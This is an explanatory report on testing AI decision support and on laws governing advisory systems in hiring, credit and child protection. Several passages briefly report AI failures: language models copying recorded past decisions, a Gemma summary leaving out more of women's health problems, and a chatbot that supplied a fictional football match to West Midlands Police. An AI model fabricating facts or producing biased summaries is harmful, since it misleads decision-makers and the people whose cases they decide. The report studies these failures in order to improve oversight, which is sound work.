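Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills did this in child protection for *Better Together* (2026), which is unrelated to the hiring paper of the same name. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers discuss reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. A new tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children.

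Placement in foster care depends partly on social workers' decisions, so it is a poor independent check on them. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records instead. Children whose scores were visible had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. The improvement on a combined measure of harm was barely statistically significant.

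The social workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The researchers estimate that they did better with the tool than they would have by following it strictly, but the estimate comes from simulations, because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical. Gaps in harm between groups of children, including gaps by ethnicity, sex and income, roughly halved. None of these changes was statistically significant, and only 3.6% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about harm to Black children.

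A test of the model alone would have missed this benefit, just as it can miss harm. It would have shown that, about 76% of the time, the tool gave a higher score to a child who later entered foster care than to one who didn't. That figure doesn't measure whether the scores help social workers protect children.

Hiding a score is technically easy, but waiting for enough cases and linking them to hospital records is expensive. The ethical difficulty is that the families in the comparison group went without something that turned out to help. Withholding a tool is defensible while nobody knows whether it does more good than harm, and a trial should have a rule for stopping once the answer is clear.

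The same pool of about 170 workers also handled both groups of families. Practice with the scores may have changed how the workers judged families whose scores they couldn't see. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, trials that randomised individual decisions gave biased results when staff changed their behaviour over time.

### The refused applicants who would have repaid

In practice, a lender can't know which of its refused applicants would have repaid, which is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier.

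Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 95% of those approved repay. Its accuracy report looks excellent. If 80% of the 400 refused applicants would also have repaid, the lender has turned away 320 sound applicants, more than a third of all its sound applicants. If only 10% would have repaid, it has turned away 40. The accuracy report is the same in both cases, because it covers only the 600 people who got loans.

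Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because after ten such years the lender has 6,000 outcomes for people it approved and none for those it refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a model predicts patients' neurological recovery. Treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. Doctors base those decisions on the same kind of judgement that the model is supposed to support, so the observed recoveries can't show whether that judgement was right about the other patients.

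The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data of a similar kind from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

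Most of Monedo's refusals therefore seem to have been right. The company historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents the same applicants, between about 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid. That is far below the 80% in the invented example but still a lot of people, and Monedo could not have estimated that share from its normal customers.

Testing on accepted customers alone also made the model look better than it was. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one. The usual test was off by about 12 percentage points on this measure. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to about one point with a statistical method that repeatedly fills in plausible outcomes for the refused applicants, based on existing risk scores. This method is much cheaper than random lending, but they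 needed the randomly approved loans to show that it worked.

The random loans were expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 went bad, compared with about 770 at the normal rate. Borrowers who can't repay may also end up with a worse credit record and a debt they would have been better off without. A lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small and choosing mostly people just below the cut-off. It can also choose the cases it would learn most from. *Hidden Tails* (2026) provides a way to rank unseen outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. Even with these measures, giving out mortgages at random would not be sensible.

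### Why agreement with the model proves little

A lender that can't observe outcomes may test its model against its own underwriters' judgments. If they agree with the model 95% of the time, the lender may conclude that the model is usually right.

Some agreement happens by chance. If a model and an underwriter each approve 90% of applicants at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Agreement also rises when the underwriter sees the model's recommendation before deciding, whether or not the recommendation is correct. In the hiring experiment by Peng and colleagues, people accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

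The model may also have copied the staff's decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested language models that were shown three past cases before deciding whether to approve a new request. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 percentage points. Four of the seven models tended to copy the recorded decisions, and an instruction reduced the effect but did not remove it.

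Compared with giving DeepSeek no examples, showing it past decisions that matched human annotators' answers made its own answers match theirs 20.5 points more often, while showing it decisions that contradicted the annotators made them match 18.6 points less often. A bank that gives a model its underwriters' old decisions and then measures how often the model's answers match them is therefore partly measuring imitation.

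A better check is to have a second underwriter review a sample of refused cases without seeing the score, the AI-written memo or the first decision. The lender should mix in approved cases so that she can't guess what happened to each file. Underwriters disagree even when no model is involved, so the lender also needs to know how often they disagree on unscored files.

Reviewing 200 files for half an hour each takes 100 hours, and another employee has to read people's private financial records. If the reviewer finds that the bank should have approved someone, the bank ought to contact her, even months later. A blind reviewer can't see what isn't in the file, such as the roadworks outside the bakery, but phoning a few of the applicants would help.

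### Systems that nobody tests

These methods work only on systems that the organisation knows it has and has decided to test. Banks have kept inventories of their models for years, and many now list AI separately. In a survey by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, 59% of respondents said their institutions did so, up from 14% a year earlier. Yet 42% said they never validated the AI systems on the separate list, and another 38% said they did so only sometimes.

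The same survey found that 44% of respondents did not monitor or test individual uses of AI, and 31% did so only ad hoc. Human review was by far the most common check, at 71%, and only 6% mentioned testing for bias or fairness. So most of these banks rely on staff to catch errors, and the survey gives little sign that they measure how well staff do it.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies narrowed their guidance to banks. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. The guidance still covers a conventional credit score, but not the language model that drafted the bakery owner's memo.

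The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Banks judge a model's importance by its purpose and by measures such as the size of the portfolio it affects. They may class some models as immaterial, and then do little more than list them and monitor their performance. A scoring model for a small portfolio of bakery loans could be classed as immaterial even if it often led the bank to refuse loans wrongly.

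An organisation can find more of its systems by listing every kind of decision it makes about people, instead of listing its software, and then asking the staff who make those decisions what they looked at. This might take an hour or two with each team, and would also turn up spreadsheets and simple rules that an AI inventory leaves out.

It might also turn up chatbots that staff use without permission, as someone at West Midlands Police apparently did. Good figures are scarce because these staff have a reason to keep quiet. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 American bankers, 17% chose unauthorised AI as the greatest human risk to AI safety, half as many as chose automation bias. The survey measured opinions about risk rather than actual use, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks. Monitoring employees' computers would produce better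 figures but intrude on their privacy. A promise not to punish people who come forward is less intrusive and may work nearly as well.

### Tests by vendors

Organisations often leave testing to the firm that sold them the system. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms rated as highly material involved third-party AI (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In the international survey described earlier, 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on outside companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026, *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*).

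A vendor can test its model honestly and still get an error rate that is wrong for a particular customer. Suppose a credit model misjudges 3% of employees and 12% of self-employed people. The vendor tests it on national data in which 10% of applicants are self-employed and reports an error rate of 3.9%. At a lender where 40% of applicants are self-employed, the same model is wrong 6.6% of the time.

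The lender would find this out by running the model on its own past applications, but vendors often give little help. Nearly half of ProSight's respondents said that 10% or fewer of their model vendors provided evidence of independent validation. Only 2% said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the hidden parts of their models. Banks seldom leave a vendor over such deficiencies; 96% of respondents had not done so in the past three years. A lender has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so that is the time to ask for test access and notice of updates.

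### Changes after approval

A model can pass a test and then get worse because its customers change or the vendor updates it. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, described the worst case as a drifting model making thousands of "slightly-wrong, discriminatory or non-compliant decisions per ..." without anyone noticing.

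Results can also change when the model stays exactly the same, because its users get used to it. The following figures are invented:

| Underwriters' experience with the tool | Wrong refusals per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 60 |
| First day with it | 40 |
| After a year with it | 55 |
| First day without it, after a year of use | 75 |

In a short pilot, the tool would appear to prevent 20 wrong refusals per 1,000 applicants, but its lasting benefit is only five. The underwriters have also become worse at working alone, perhaps because they no longer practise reading the accounts. Wang and Baiocchi call the change during use the habituation effect. They call the difference between people who have lost the tool and people who never had it the skilling effect. This effect can also be positive, if the tool teaches its users something.

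Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation. They propose a trial in which some staff always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. This design separates the effects in the table, but it needs many decision-makers and a long trial. It also takes the tool away from people who may have come to depend on it, so someone should check their decisions closely for the first few weeks afterwards.

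### Why incident records undercount the harm

Many organisations find faults in their systems through complaints, which works best when people can see what went wrong. Suppose that, of the 320 sound applicants the invented lender refused, 32 suspect a mistake and eight complain. If the lender traces only one of those complaints to the model, its incident log will have one entry.

The website chatbot in the earlier comparison harmed 600 people. If half of them notice and a quarter of those complain, the bank gets 75 complaints, all of which it can trace because it keeps the transcripts. A manager who reads the log will conclude that the chatbot is the problem.

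Some people don't know that anyone made a decision about them. In the Colorado county, families the teams chose not to investigate often never learned that someone had reported them, so a child a team wrongly passed over wouldn't know that a score had played a part. In Allegheny County, where staff use the similar score mentioned earlier, the Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores.

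Banks don't seem well prepared to report the failures they do find. When Wolters Kluwer asked bankers which part of responding to AI incidents their bank was least prepared for, 38% chose reporting failures to regulators and 34% chose shutting a model down. The survey doesn't show that 72% of banks lack these abilities, as American Banker's headline claimed, because respondents had to pick one area and even a well-prepared bank would have a weakest one.

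Regulators can't easily fill the gap. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that only 24% of the financial authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

Override logs can supply some of the missing incidents. Each time an underwriter correctly overrides the model, she has found an error, but few people would think to report it because no harm resulted. If she corrects 30 similar errors in a month, she and her colleagues have probably missed others.

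### Comparing outcomes by group

Organisations can also compare how different groups fare to look for harm that no individual could recognise. The comparison should cover final decisions and, where possible, later outcomes, such as whether refused applicants found a loan elsewhere.

Test results need a margin of error. If a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 54 of 100 women, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points in the men's favour to 8 in the women's. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women and the same approval rates, the range narrows to 3 to 9 points in the men's favour. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 of 28 sets of results from research on fairness in hiring tools gave no such range.

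They also reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked equally qualified candidates with names typical of White or Black men. The average impact ratio was 0.763, but individual results ran from 0.042 to 1.0, and about 55% fell below the usual threshold of 0.8. Some of that may be chance. If someone picked 50 people from two large, equal groups by tossing a coin, the ratio would fall below 0.8 almost half the time. (As the pymetrics study showed, an average can also hide bias in particular jobs.)

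The calculation is easy, but the data can be hard to get. The lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and people may reasonably not want to tell a lender their race or whether they have a disability. Applicants can answer more safely if only a separate team, not the underwriters, can see their answers.

### Are such tests too costly for low-stakes tools?

Many tools, such as software that books meeting rooms, don't need a randomised trial. Staff time is also limited, and 69% of ProSight's respondents named cost as a barrier to expanding their validation work, making it the most common one.

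But the tests differ greatly in cost. Random lending is expensive and makes sense only for lenders that make many small loans. The blind review of 200 files would cost about £4,000 if an underwriter's time costs £40 an hour. The underwriting score in the earlier comparison did £480,000 of damage a year, so the review would be worth its cost to society if it led to changes that prevented 1% of that damage. The bank bears the cost and applicants get most of the benefit, which may explain why banks don't run these reviews more often.

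A small test can also check whether a tool is low-stakes. If a reviewer rereads 100 randomly chosen refusals and finds none that the bank should have approved, the true share of detectable mistakes is probably below 3%. If she finds ten, the tool needs a more thorough test.

The objection is most convincing for small organisations. A credit union that makes 40 business loans a year will never have enough cases for a useful comparison between groups, however much it spends. It can still log recommendations and have someone reread a few refusals. For statistical tests, it would have to pool its records with those of other lenders using the same model, and only the vendor knows who they all are.

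## How the law treats a system that only advises

Even an organisation that would rather not test its decision support may be legally required to audit it, tell people about it or reconsider a decision. Many of these duties apply only when the system contributes enough to the decision. Lawmakers have set that threshold differently, so the same tool can be subject to strict rules in one city and almost none in another.

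Suppose a tool scores 1,000 job applicants and ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 50 applications, with the scores beside them, and invites ten people to interview. She could open the other 950 applications but never does. She then approves all 990 rejections, so formally a person has made every decision.

### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

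Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the recruiter's signature alone is not enough to take the hiring tool outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The recruiter probably meets that standard for the 40 people she read about and turned down, but not for the 950 whose applications she never opened.

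In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, arguing that it supplied information and its customers made the decisions. If the Court had accepted this argument, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

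After this ruling, a score's influence on a decision can matter more than who signs it, but the Court did not say how much influence is enough. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse the applicant. Some of those applicants were presumably bad risks whom a bank would have refused anyway, so the refusal rate overstates the score's influence.

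### The AI Act's exemption for minor contributions

The EU's AI Act classifies a system first by its purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify for the exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, spots departures from past decisions or does a preparatory task.

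The exemption for a "preparatory task" is never available to a listed system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or finances. Almost any decision support could otherwise pass for preparatory, since every score comes before the decision. The hiring tool profiles people, so it is high-risk however carefully the recruiter reads. A tool that only translates CVs could probably use the exemption. One that summarises them is harder to classify, and the vendor makes the first assessment.

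Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them and stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### New York and California

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's narrow definition of that phrase, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

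An employer is therefore not covered by the law if it gives a tool's score a weight of 30% and gives experience and an interview 35% each. But if all the finalists have similar experience and interview marks, the score decides who gets the job despite having the lowest weight.

California has several sets of rules. Its privacy regulations apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the system's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

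The state's civil rights regulations have a much lower threshold for coverage: they apply discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or "facilitate" human ones. The regulations strongly encourage bias audits but do not require them, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

A third law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a 2025 bill that also covered hiring, as the law firm Ballard Spahr reported in *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill*. The trade publication HR Dive quoted his objection to notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

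The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bans employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading.

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used, which is a serious weakness. If a warehouse system marks a worker as slow because her scanner was faulty, the scanner's records will support the wrong rating. However, once the authorities show that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules.

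The legislature weakened SB 947 before passing it, removing workers' right to sue for damages and giving them a description of 12 months of their data instead of a copy (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* comes closest to regulating influence as defined here. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that this threshold is much lower than the one in California's privacy rules.

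Proving that an output affected a decision is hard, so the state's Department of Law has proposed presuming that it did in certain cases. Fisher Phillips noted that under the August draft of the department's rules, the presumption would apply if a recruiter looked at a ranked list and hired from the top of it. The October draft kept the presumption. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it applies when the output concerns the person, was reviewed by the decision-maker and is "consistent with the outcome". An employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information.

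Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", since a reviewer might have reached the same answer unaided. That is true, but the presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the records. The employer could also measure the tool's influence by hiding its scores from reviewers in a random sample of cases.

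The law's exclusion for summaries is harder to defend. It covers tools that a person uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. When Google's Gemma summarised London care notes, it left out more of women's health problems than men's. A summary like that could change a decision without any score or recommendation, yet the tool would probably be exempt, while one that writes a credit memo recommending refusal would not be. The tool that wrote the bakery owner's memo, which described a 9% default risk as "elevated risk", could be classed either way.

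### The hiring tool under each rule

The table applies each test to the recruiter's two groups of rejected applicants, ignoring start dates. Connecticut's test comes from its 2026 AI law, which covers output that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026).

| Rule | What the system must do | 40 applicants she read | 950 she never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
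| GDPR, Article 22 | Decide alone, or produce a score on which others draw strongly | Probably not | Probably |
| EU AI Act | Have a listed purpose and profile people | Yes | Yes |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Outweigh every other criterion, or overrule them | Depends on the weights | Yes |
| California privacy rules | Decide without real human involvement | No | Probably |
| California civil rights rules | Make or facilitate a decision | Yes | Yes |
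| California SB 947 | Be the main basis for discipline or dismissal | No | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome | Presumably | Yes |
| Connecticut | Be a substantial factor | Probably | Yes |

Several of these tests can have different results for different applicants in the same hiring round. An employer that looks only at how its recruiter handles applicants at the top of the list may conclude that a person makes all the decisions, and overlook the much larger group whose applications nobody read.

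### What is in force in December 2026

Many of the new duties have not started yet.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 |
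| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | Layoff disclosure since 1 October 2026; notice to applicants and employees from 1 October 2027 |

The EU's delay comes from the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so applicants in Europe can already use the SCHUFA ruling.

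Colorado's law replaces one from 2024 that never took effect. A federal court had blocked enforcement of the old law in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the replacement drops the requirements for impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and relies mainly on disclosure. A lender could therefore comply with the new law without testing whether its model discriminates, although discrimination law still applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start date.

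In Connecticut, employers that give formal notice of a mass layoff must now tell the state's labour department whether the layoff is "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* describes a similar requirement that California passed in September.

Laws that require employers to disclose job cuts caused by AI seem to be written for automation. An employer that replaces 300 clerks with software clearly has to say so. It is less clear what an executive should report if she asked a chatbot which of two factories to close and would probably have closed the same one anyway. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that US employers have cited AI for 142,393 job cuts so far in 2026, or 21% of the total. That figure is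 based on employers' stated reasons and doesn't show how often AI advised on whom to dismiss.

The federal government has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact liability, and the legal opinion of June 2026 described earlier went further. Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September with joint guidance calling the doctrine lawful and enforceable, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so the agencies can stop bringing such cases but can't repeal the provision. Applicants can still sue on their own, but they rarely have the evidence they need.

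### Do employers comply with New York's audit rule?

Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a legal duty to audit. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs didn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. An employer whose audit goes badly also has a reason to conclude that the law never applied to it.

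In December 2025, New York State's comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one problem in a review of 32 companies, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Mills reports that officials had also misdirected complaints, and that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

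Full compliance would still leave large gaps. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination claim. An audit can use pooled data from several employers, which can hide large differences between jobs. The audit examines only the tool's output, so it doesn't show whether recruiters later widened or narrowed the disparity between groups.

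### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over advisory hiring tools is against a vendor, Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and that the tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this. It told HR Dive (2026) that its products focus "on human decision-making" and that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability.

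The court has made several rulings on which claims can go ahead:

- In July 2024, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let most of the disparate-impact claims continue. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), it rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it.
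- In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin conditionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to bring their age claims together. This requires little evidence, and Workday can challenge it later.
- In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees.
- In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed, including for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday ran the screening from California. A disability claim based on signs such as employment gaps also survived. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring.

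None of these rulings found that Workday's tools discriminate. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that the June decision was not a ruling on the merits.

The reasoning about agents resembles that in SCHUFA. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a hypothetical the court used, in which a vendor secretly programs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they do not intend to discriminate, and if the vendor is not liable either, nobody is. Both courts worried that neither the firm that produces a score nor the firm that acts on it would be held responsible.

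Workday argues that its customers set the hiring criteria and make the decisions. Judge Lin held that the applicants could proceed together regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). That weight may still become important, because recommendations that an employer ignored can't have caused its rejections. If the software grades applicants, the parties could estimate the recommendations' influence by comparing people just above and just below a grade boundary, as Stevenson and Doleac did with Virginia's sentencing score.

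### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, do not have to prove discrimination. Eightfold sells software that ranks candidates by their "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs allege that the company gathers information about applicants from outside sources, including social media, and compiles reports on them without their knowledge. Eightfold has said it uses data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media.

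The plaintiffs argue that these profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks on job applicants. If so, an employer would need an applicant's written permission to obtain one. Before rejecting her, the employer would have to give her a copy, and she could dispute mistakes in it.

These duties apply when an employer bases a rejection "in whole or in part" on a report, a lower threshold than most newer AI laws set, so they still apply when a person signs off on the decision. The dispute is over whether Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, which may depend on where the data came from. A score based only on the CV an applicant sent to the employer looks less like a background check than one based on information from elsewhere. The court has not found that Eightfold broke the law.

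### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many of these laws assume that a human reviewer makes a system safer. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies algorithms in government, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. His argument has four premises:

1. Governments permit risky systems on condition that a person oversees them.
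2. People often can't provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The promise of oversight still makes faulty systems seem acceptable.
4. When a system fails, the blame falls on the person overseeing it instead of on the vendor or the managers who chose it.

Green concludes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

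California's privacy rules fit the first premise well, because adding a qualified reviewer can take a system outside the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act fits it less well, because besides human oversight it requires vendors to manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy standards.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. In the University of Washington experiment, people largely followed biased advice. But recruiters at Jobindex corrected part of their tool's imbalance, and social workers in Colorado seem to have done better with a risk score than the score would have done alone. A more accurate premise would be that nobody can assume oversight works without testing it, which is still enough to support Green's conclusion.

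The third premise is the hardest to test because it depends on what organisations would have done without the promise of oversight. Some might have rejected a bad system, while others might have used it without a reviewer, which would be worse for the people affected unless the reviewer adds more errors than she removes. The premise is most plausible where a reviewer's signature is the main reason for calling a tool low-risk, as it is for some banks and insurers.

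Madeleine Elish, another American researcher, calls a person in the position the fourth premise describes a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An underwriter with three minutes per file could easily end up in this position. But blame doesn't always fall on junior staff. The investigation into West Midlands Police includes the former chief constable, and Mobley sued the vendor but no recruiters.

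Green's remedy would be slow and expensive because it requires evidence like that from the child protection trial in Colorado. Private companies also have no obvious equivalent of public approval. A regulator could instead require large lenders and employers to test oversight of their most consequential systems, and let small firms rely on their vendors' tests. Colorado's law takes a cheaper approach. It defines meaningful review as review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output", but doesn't require the deployer to measure whether reviewers do this.

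### What notice, reasons and appeal can do

People can't ask for an explanation of a model's output if they don't know about the model. Notice is meant to solve this, but it can be very general. In Colorado, a deployer can give the required advance notice through a prominent link near where people apply. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must give a more useful notice that describes the decision and the system's part in it.

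These rules depend on the organisation recognising that they cover its system. Under SB 947, an employer has to notify a dismissed worker only if it "primarily relied" on the system, and the employer decides whether it did. An organisation also can't disclose a chatbot if it doesn't know that staff are using one without permission. The chief constable of West Midlands Police did not know that AI had supplied the fictional football match, so he could not have disclosed this to Maccabi's supporters.

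In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, a customer had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result could help.

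An explanation of that kind might have helped the bakery owner. If her bank had written that she would have qualified for quick approval without the three-month fall in takings, she would have known to mention the roadworks.

A right to correct her data would not have helped, because her accounts were accurate. Colorado's law lets people correct factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. She would have needed a new review that considered the roadworks. The law offers one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it is doubtful that the law covers business loans.

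Appeals also help only the people who file them. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people, and ten of them appeal after a letter that gives only vague reasons. Even a perfect reviewer can help only those ten. If specific reasons persuade 30 people to appeal, the reviewer can help those 30, but the other 70 still have no loan. To find them, the lender would have to reread refusals that nobody has challenged. In Colorado, those 70 could not sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

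Some people harmed by an AI recommendation have no decision to appeal. Recruiters who search a CV database contact a few people and send no rejection to the rest. If a bank refuses a bakery owner a loan, the baker the owner would have hired gets no notice, because he never applied to the bank and it made no decision about him. The same is true of a veteran whose hospital loses a maintenance contract because an AI tool flagged the contract as unnecessary.
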